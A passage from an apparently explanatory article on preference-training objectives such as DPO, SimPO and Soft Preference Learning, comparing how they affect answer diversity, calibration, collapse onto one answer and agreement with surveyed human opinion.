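which is lowest for a 70/30 vote when the policy makes coffee 7/3 times as likely as tea. SimPO's two additions move it away from this target. For two responses of 50 tokens and β = 2, the entropy weight is 0.04, and with no margin the loss is lowest when the policy's odds for coffee are about 1.6 billion to 1. A margin of 1 sharpens the preference further, because the best-fitting reward difference then corresponds to a split of 81/19 instead of 70/30.

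The length adjustment has a practical purpose, however. If one response has 50 tokens and another has 250, exact matching requires the two to have similar total probabilities. A language model can achieve this only by assigning a probability close to 1 to nearly every token in the longer response. Comparing per-token averages avoids this requirement, but the probabilities of whole responses then no longer match the preference probabilities.

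Çağatan and Akgün offer two reasons why SimPO is more stable than online training with an entropy bonus. First, its training data is fixed, so the policy can't explore strange texts and receive high rewards for them. Second, the margin may partly replace the reference model. In DPO, the reference model contributes the difference between its log probabilities for the two responses. The average of this difference stayed within a fairly narrow range during a DPO run with the 1B model, so a fixed margin could approximate it. But SimPO can perform comparably to DPO even with a margin of 0, so the margin can't be the whole explanation.

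Using fixed data does not fully prevent overoptimisation either. The 1B model trained with SimPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, overoptimised at every margin, and larger margins made this worse. It performed much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷. In the failed runs, the probabilities of the recorded responses fell sharply, including those of the responses people had chosen.

The loss allows this because it depends only on how the policy's probabilities for the two recorded responses compare. For the unadjusted version with α = 1, a policy that suggests coffee 70% of the time and tea 30% has the same loss as one that suggests coffee 0.7% of the time, tea 0.3% and generates nonsense the other 99%. Starting from a fluent model and training it gently makes the nonsense less likely, but the loss itself doesn't rule it out.

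## Which objective gives more varied and less skewed answers?

A policy that falls well short of matching the choice probabilities can still give more varied answers than one trained with a KL penalty, depending on which kind of variety we measure.

*Token entropy* measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token. *Variety of wording* is how much the text changes between responses, and *variety of viewpoint* is how much the recommendations or claims change. *Agreement with a population* is how closely the model's share of each viewpoint matches the share among people. A model that always recommends coffee, but in a hundred different phrasings, has high token entropy and varied wording but only one viewpoint. A model that recommends coffee and tea equally often, with one fixed sentence for each, has the most varied viewpoints possible with two drinks. But if 70% of people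 prefer coffee and 30% prefer tea, the model would agree with them better if it recommended coffee 70% of the time.

### When one kind of variety rises and another falls

GX-Chen and colleagues measured several kinds of variety in the same models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on chat requests, using a reward model to score its responses. They then tested it on creative prompts and scored those responses with a second reward model. The table compares the starting model with versions trained using two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, and using the team's own method, which rescales the rewards of good responses.

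| Model | Score from second reward model | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| Rescaled rewards, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| Rescaled rewards, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

GRPO raised the variety of word sequences by a fifth but lowered the variety of meaning by an eighth. (The third measure, variety of meaning, compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means.) Rescaling the rewards made the wording even more varied but did not restore the lost variety of meaning. Rescaling combined with a forward KL penalty produced the most distinct answers, but the standard errors in that column are about 0.25, so the gain from 4.01 to 4.62 could be partly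 chance.

Conditional matching produced a similar conflict, since entropy fell per token while longer responses raised it for the text as a whole.

Garbled text makes variety of viewpoint especially hard to measure. Slocum and colleagues had their models write 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass test, and GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). For the median statement, the ratings were spread about equally under Soft Preference Learning at a global temperature (α/β) of 2 and DPO at a token-level temperature of 1.4, and more widely under both than under ordinary DPO. But one of the published DPO responses at 1.4, on whether class divides people more than nationality does, breaks down into fragments of words, and GPT-4o-mini still rated it "strongly agree". Some of the apparent range of opinion is therefore probably noise.

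The Soft Preference Learning response to the same statement is readable, but it includes an apparently invented quotation from Frantz Fanon. Slocum and colleagues did not compare the spread of ratings with the views of any population, so their test is evidence of more varied viewpoints but does not show whether the model represents people more accurately.

### Quality against variety in Soft Preference Learning

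For their main chat experiment, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. They kept β at 0.1 and varied the global temperature from 1 (equivalent to ordinary DPO) to 11. For comparison, they sampled from the DPO model at token-level temperatures up to 1.5.

Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off between quality and diversity than token-level temperature in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. The quality measures were win rate against GPT-4 on 500 mostly technical requests, average reward from a separate reward model, and the probability of the responses under the reference model. The diversity measures were based on embeddings, on how far responses disagreed logically, and on how much their content differed.

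Soft Preference Learning had a smaller margin over DPO combined with filters that discard improbable tokens during generation. It beat all of these combinations in six of the nine comparisons. The filters need no retraining, so they are the more relevant alternative for many developers.

With β at 0.1, a global temperature of 10 gives the votes their exact weight, so the run at 11 went slightly past that point. Intermediate settings gave the best results. Most responses were intelligible even at 11, probably because training started from a fluent model and did not take it all the way to the best policy.

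The mathematics experiments tested whether varied answers help a model solve problems. Slocum and colleagues took a version of Mistral-7B already fine-tuned on chat transcripts and trained it on UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-generated preferences. They sampled 128 attempts at each of 200 problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 200 from MATH (a harder collection), and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. "Hard" GSM8K problems were those that Mistral-7B-Instruct needed more than 64 attempts to solve. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

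| Method | GSM8K hard, 1 attempt | GSM8K hard, 128 attempts | MATH hard, 128 attempts | GSM8K medium, 128 attempts | MATH medium, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.4 | 48.8 | 28.0 | 85.3 | 69.1 |
| DPO, token temperature 1.1 | 1.2 | 54.1 | 30.6 | 80.2 | 62.7 |
| DPO, token temperature 1.2 | 0.6 | 21.7 | 21.3 | 63.9 | 46.9 |
| Soft Preference Learning, global temperature 1.1 | 1.2 | 58.3 | 29.2 | 81.1 | 62.0 |
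| Soft Preference Learning, global temperature 1.2 | 0.9 | 43.1 | 31.9 | 74.4 | 67.0 |

On hard GSM8K problems, the best Soft Preference Learning model solved 10 percentage points more than DPO and 4 more than DPO with token-level temperature. It matched DPO's 128-attempt result in 84 attempts. This is partly because 30–40% of DPO's 128 final answers to a problem repeated earlier ones. Soft Preference Learning produced 17% more distinct answers on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH.

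DPO did better on medium problems, and on easy ones it led until nearly every method had solved nearly all of them. With a single attempt at an easy GSM8K problem, DPO was right 34% of the time, compared with 24% for Soft Preference Learning at 1.1. A user who asks once and can't check the answer is better off with DPO.

The gains on hard problems also depend on the temperature and sampling method. The best global temperature was 1.1 on GSM8K and 1.2 on MATH, and 1.2 did worse than DPO on GSM8K. With only 200 problems per dataset, the ten-point lead on GSM8K amounts to at most 19 problems. When Slocum and colleagues repeated the test with min-p sampling, which drops any token much less probable than the most likely one, DPO did better on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did better on hard MATH problems.

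The experiment used entropy weights of only 0.11 and 0.12, so it supports slightly loosening the usual objective but provides almost no evidence about matching preference probabilities.

Slocum and colleagues also tested calibration on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. When a well-calibrated model gives an answer a probability of 80%, it is right 80% of the time. DPO made the model more overconfident than it was before preference training. Raising the global temperature corrected this and eventually made the model better calibrated than it was at the start. Temperatures slightly above 1 also improved accuracy.

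The test measures calibration by comparing the model's confidence with the correct answers. The case for matching uses a different kind of calibration, which compares the model's probabilities with the share of people who hold each belief. A model could be perfectly calibrated on the test while giving a probability of 5% to a misconception that half of all people share.

### When answers can be checked

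Much of the 2026 research on lost variety concerns tasks where a program can check the answer. A correct answer usually earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so all correct answers are equally good and there are no vote shares to match. A model that finds only one of several valid solutions has lost variety, but it has not misrepresented anyone's preferences. In preference training, by contrast, acceptable responses have different rewards, and the differences reflect how people voted.

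In a simple test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both numbers equally. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up outputting only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. With rescaled rewards, many runs produced both numbers almost equally often and still learned the required format.

The best policy under a KL penalty would keep the reference model's ratio between the two numbers, so it can't fully explain the collapse. The runs that settled on 2, the less favoured number, are even harder to explain this way.

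*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* offers an explanation for why maximising reward reduces variety. Suppose valid answers earn a reward of 1 and invalid ones earn 0, and a model gives valid answer A 50% of the time, valid answer B 30% of the time and invalid answers otherwise. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B each score 0.2 above average. A gradient step changes each answer's logit (the number that the software converts into a probability) in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for A and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for B. A therefore becomes more likely relative to B, although both earn the same reward, and this makes the next step more unequal.

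However, as invalid answers disappear, the advantage of the valid ones shrinks towards zero and the drift slows. In the test with 1 and 2, random differences in which number the model sampled probably contributed too. A strong enough KL penalty stops the drift, because it adds a term to each update that favours an answer more strongly as its probability falls below the reference model's. The paper therefore goes too far in describing collapse as inevitable whatever the regularisation.

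The paper's remedy divides each answer's reward by its frequency in the current group of samples. The researchers tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles for which they could list every valid answer, and kept a KL penalty in all the methods. Compared with GRPO, the remedy raised the share of valid answers found from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% for Boolean programs. The gain depends on being able to estimate frequencies from a small sample. With groups of four samples, the share for causal graphs rose only to 18%.

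Another of their experiments resembles the problem of counting paraphrases. A program moves through a grid to one of two equally rewarded destinations, with 35 routes to the first and 7 to the second. GRPO with an entropy bonus went to the first destination nearly 100% of the time. Under matching, which treats each route as a separate option, the program would go there 35/42, or 83%, of the time. The remedy, which counts destinations instead of routes, kept the two in rough balance. Counting opinions instead of texts would again require a rule for deciding which texts express the same opinion.

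Both research groups also trained models that design drug molecules, and the results again depend on the measure used. On one task, rescaling rewards raised the number of different high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, but the number of structurally dissimilar molecules did not rise (67 without rescaling, 59 with it). On a second task, dividing rewards by frequency raised the number of high-scoring molecules from 1 to 1,478. That improvement looks less impressive because the same standard algorithm found 5,433 molecules in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments on a task of the same name. The set-ups evidently differed, and the baseline that found one molecule may not have been working properly.

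Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that the usual reverse KL penalty narrows the policy, and that removing it leaves nothing to stop the model from forgetting other solutions. They replaced it with forward KL or with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the policy and the starting model symmetrically. Both penalties can use samples from the starting model, so training keeps revisiting solutions that the model already knew. On mathematics and database queries, these replacements improved accuracy with one attempt and with several.

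Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, are less optimistic about changing the divergence. They trained models from two families with five standard methods, including one with a KL penalty and one with a Jensen–Shannon penalty. With each method, accuracy improved and then dropped abruptly, which they attribute to the models losing all but one solution strategy. They prove that neither penalty can prevent this loss if the best strategy's reward exceeds the others' by enough relative to β. For the KL penalty, this follows from the formula for the best policy.

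The two findings are compatible if a different divergence delays the collapse without preventing it. Huang and colleagues propose prompting the model with several solution methods for each problem and balancing how fast it learns them, which improved accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over strong alternatives. This result suggests that the variety of the training samples can matter as much as the form of the penalty.

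### Three sources of skew

Varied answers can still lean too far towards some preferences. This can happen because the objective distorts the raters' votes, the raters differ from the users, or the raters favour familiar text regardless of its merits. Matching preference probabilities removes only the distortion caused by the objective.

Raters' preferences can differ from users' preferences. If 70% of raters prefer coffee to tea but only 40% of users do, a matching policy suggests coffee 70% of the time and pleases 46% of users. A reward-maximising policy always suggests coffee and pleases only 40%, although always suggesting tea would please 60%. To correct the raters' skew, a developer would need to recruit different raters or give more weight to the votes of underrepresented groups.

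Annotators also tend to prefer familiar text, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call *typicality bias* in *Verbalized Sampling*. They relate it to findings in cognitive psychology, confirm it in preference datasets, and argue that it plays a central part in the loss of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises the evidence that annotators tend to prefer the response to which a pretrained model assigns a higher probability, even when both responses are equally correct. A reward model that fits these preferences perfectly also learns the bias.

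We can estimate the effect by supposing that raters add b × log π_ref(y|x) to their real opinion of each response, where b measures how strongly familiarity sways them. Substituting this reward into the general formula for two responses gives

log odds of the policy = (1/α) × log odds of real preference + ((β + b)/α) × log odds of the reference model.

Suppose two responses are equally good, but the reference model is four times as likely to produce one of them, which we call the familiar response. With b = 0.5, raters favour the familiar response by 4^0.5, or 2 to 1. The table shows how often the best policy gives the familiar response, as a percentage.

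| Objective | Unbiased raters (b = 0) | Raters who favour familiar text (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, α = β = 1 | 80 | 89 |
| KL penalty, α = β = 0.1 | 80 | 99.98 |
| Separate weights, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 67 | 98.5 |
| Matching, α = 1, β = 0 | 50 | 67 |

Matching preserves the raters' 2-to-1 preference, while maximising reward with a KL penalty of 0.1 turns it into odds of about 4,000 to 1. *Verbalized Sampling* contrasts its data-based explanation with earlier ones based on the algorithm. But in this calculation the data and the algorithm act together, because a small entropy weight multiplies whatever bias the data contain.

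In principle, a developer could cancel the bias by setting the reference weight to −b. This would reward text that is improbable under the reference model, including nonsense, so applying it to whole texts would be risky.

### How far models depart from surveys

Opinion surveys allow a direct check of how well a model's answers match a population's. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares four small instruction-tuned models with responses to two US surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, and to the international World Values Survey. Each prompt describes a demographic group, asks a survey question and lists the possible answers. The researchers then divide the model's collision probability (how often two answers to the same question match) by that of people from the group.

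A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's. Three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey, so their answers were too uniform. For example, if five answers to a question are equally popular, two people agree 20% of the time. With a ratio of 2.92, two of the model's answers would agree 58% of the time, about as often as if it gave one answer three quarters of the time. All three models had their highest ratios on the World Values Survey. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1.

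The paper cites a 2026 benchmark by Xie and colleagues, in which 15 language models also understated the differences between people across seven surveys. But when the same four small models wrote programs, two of them produced more varied solutions than human programmers did.

The survey results don't show that reward maximisation caused the uniformity, because the researchers tested finished models and did not compare them at each stage of training. They cite Karouzos and colleagues, who found that some model families lose most of their variety in supervised fine-tuning and others in direct preference optimisation. They also cite Kirk and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

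A ratio of 1 also doesn't guarantee that the model's most common answer matches the population's, since swapping the shares of two answers leaves the collision probability unchanged. A small KL divergence from the population's answers to the model's does guarantee similar collision probabilities. The paper proves that they differ by at most the square root of this divergence, so a divergence of 0.01 limits the difference to 0.1.

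The researchers then fine-tuned the models on individual people's survey answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples sometimes made the ratios worse, and raised Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the General Social Survey to 2.22. For questions with a fixed list of answers, ordinary supervised fine-tuning can therefore also bring a model's answers closer to a population's, without pairwise votes or the Bradley-Terry model.

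Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Slocum and colleagues made this kind of comparison, so it is still an open question whether either method brings a model's opinions closer to those of a real population.

### Offering several answers

The conflict between pleasing the majority and representing the minority eases if users can see more than one response. Suppose a share p of users prefers coffee and the rest prefer tea. If the model makes k independent suggestions, each of them coffee with probability q, the share of users who see the drink they prefer is

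p × [1 − (1 − q)^k] + (1 − p) × [1 − q^k].

For k above 1, setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1/(k − 1)).

Suppose 70% of users prefer coffee, 30% prefer another drink, and a model makes k independent suggestions to each user. The policy that offers the most users a drink they prefer is the one that maximises reward with an entropy weight of α = k − 1 and no reference term. With one suggestion, α is 0, so the best policy maximises reward alone and always suggests coffee. With two, α is 1, so the best policy matches the vote. Matching gives 79% of users a drink they prefer, compared with 70% if the model suggests coffee twice. With three suggestions, the best policy is more even than the vote and suggests coffee 60% of the time.

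The best policy agrees exactly with matching only when there are two options. If people's favourites are coffee, tea and water in the ratio 7 : 3 : 2, the best policy for two independent suggestions gives water zero probability. Under that policy, 66% of users get their favourite in at least one suggestion, compared with 64% under matching, so matching is still close to the best.

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study the general problem, in which a user picks a favourite from k responses. They ask how often a policy can guarantee that this favourite satisfies the user at least as well as a single response from any rival policy. The highest possible guarantee is k/(k + 1), or 67% for two responses, 75% for three and 90% for nine.

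To reach it, they train a policy in a game with k + 1 players, each of whom gives one response and wins if the user likes it best. When all the players use the same policy, each wins 1/(k + 1) of the time by symmetry. If that shared policy is an equilibrium, no player can do better by switching, so any other policy wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time against k responses from the equilibrium policy.

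Sampling more responses helps little if the policy always gives the majority's favourite. If 51% of users prefer one response and 49% prefer another, a hundred copies of the first still satisfy only 51% of users. Cai and Zheng prove that a policy trained by Nash learning from human feedback can't guarantee a win rate meaningfully above one half, however many responses it gives.

Independent draws can also waste samples by repeating one another. In the two-drink example, a model that lists both coffee and tea satisfies everyone, and a developer can get such a list without changing the training objective. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, prompts the model to give several responses and a probability for each.

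Asking for probabilities may add little beyond asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that verbalized sampling performs about as well as, or slightly worse than, simply asking a model for all the answers it can think of. On a set of simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of them in its first 100 answers when asked for everything, and 87% when it also had to state probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92% without probabilities and 94% with them. Moving the request from the user's prompt to the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, made a bigger difference, reducing GPT-4o's coverage to between 76% and 78% with or without probabilities.
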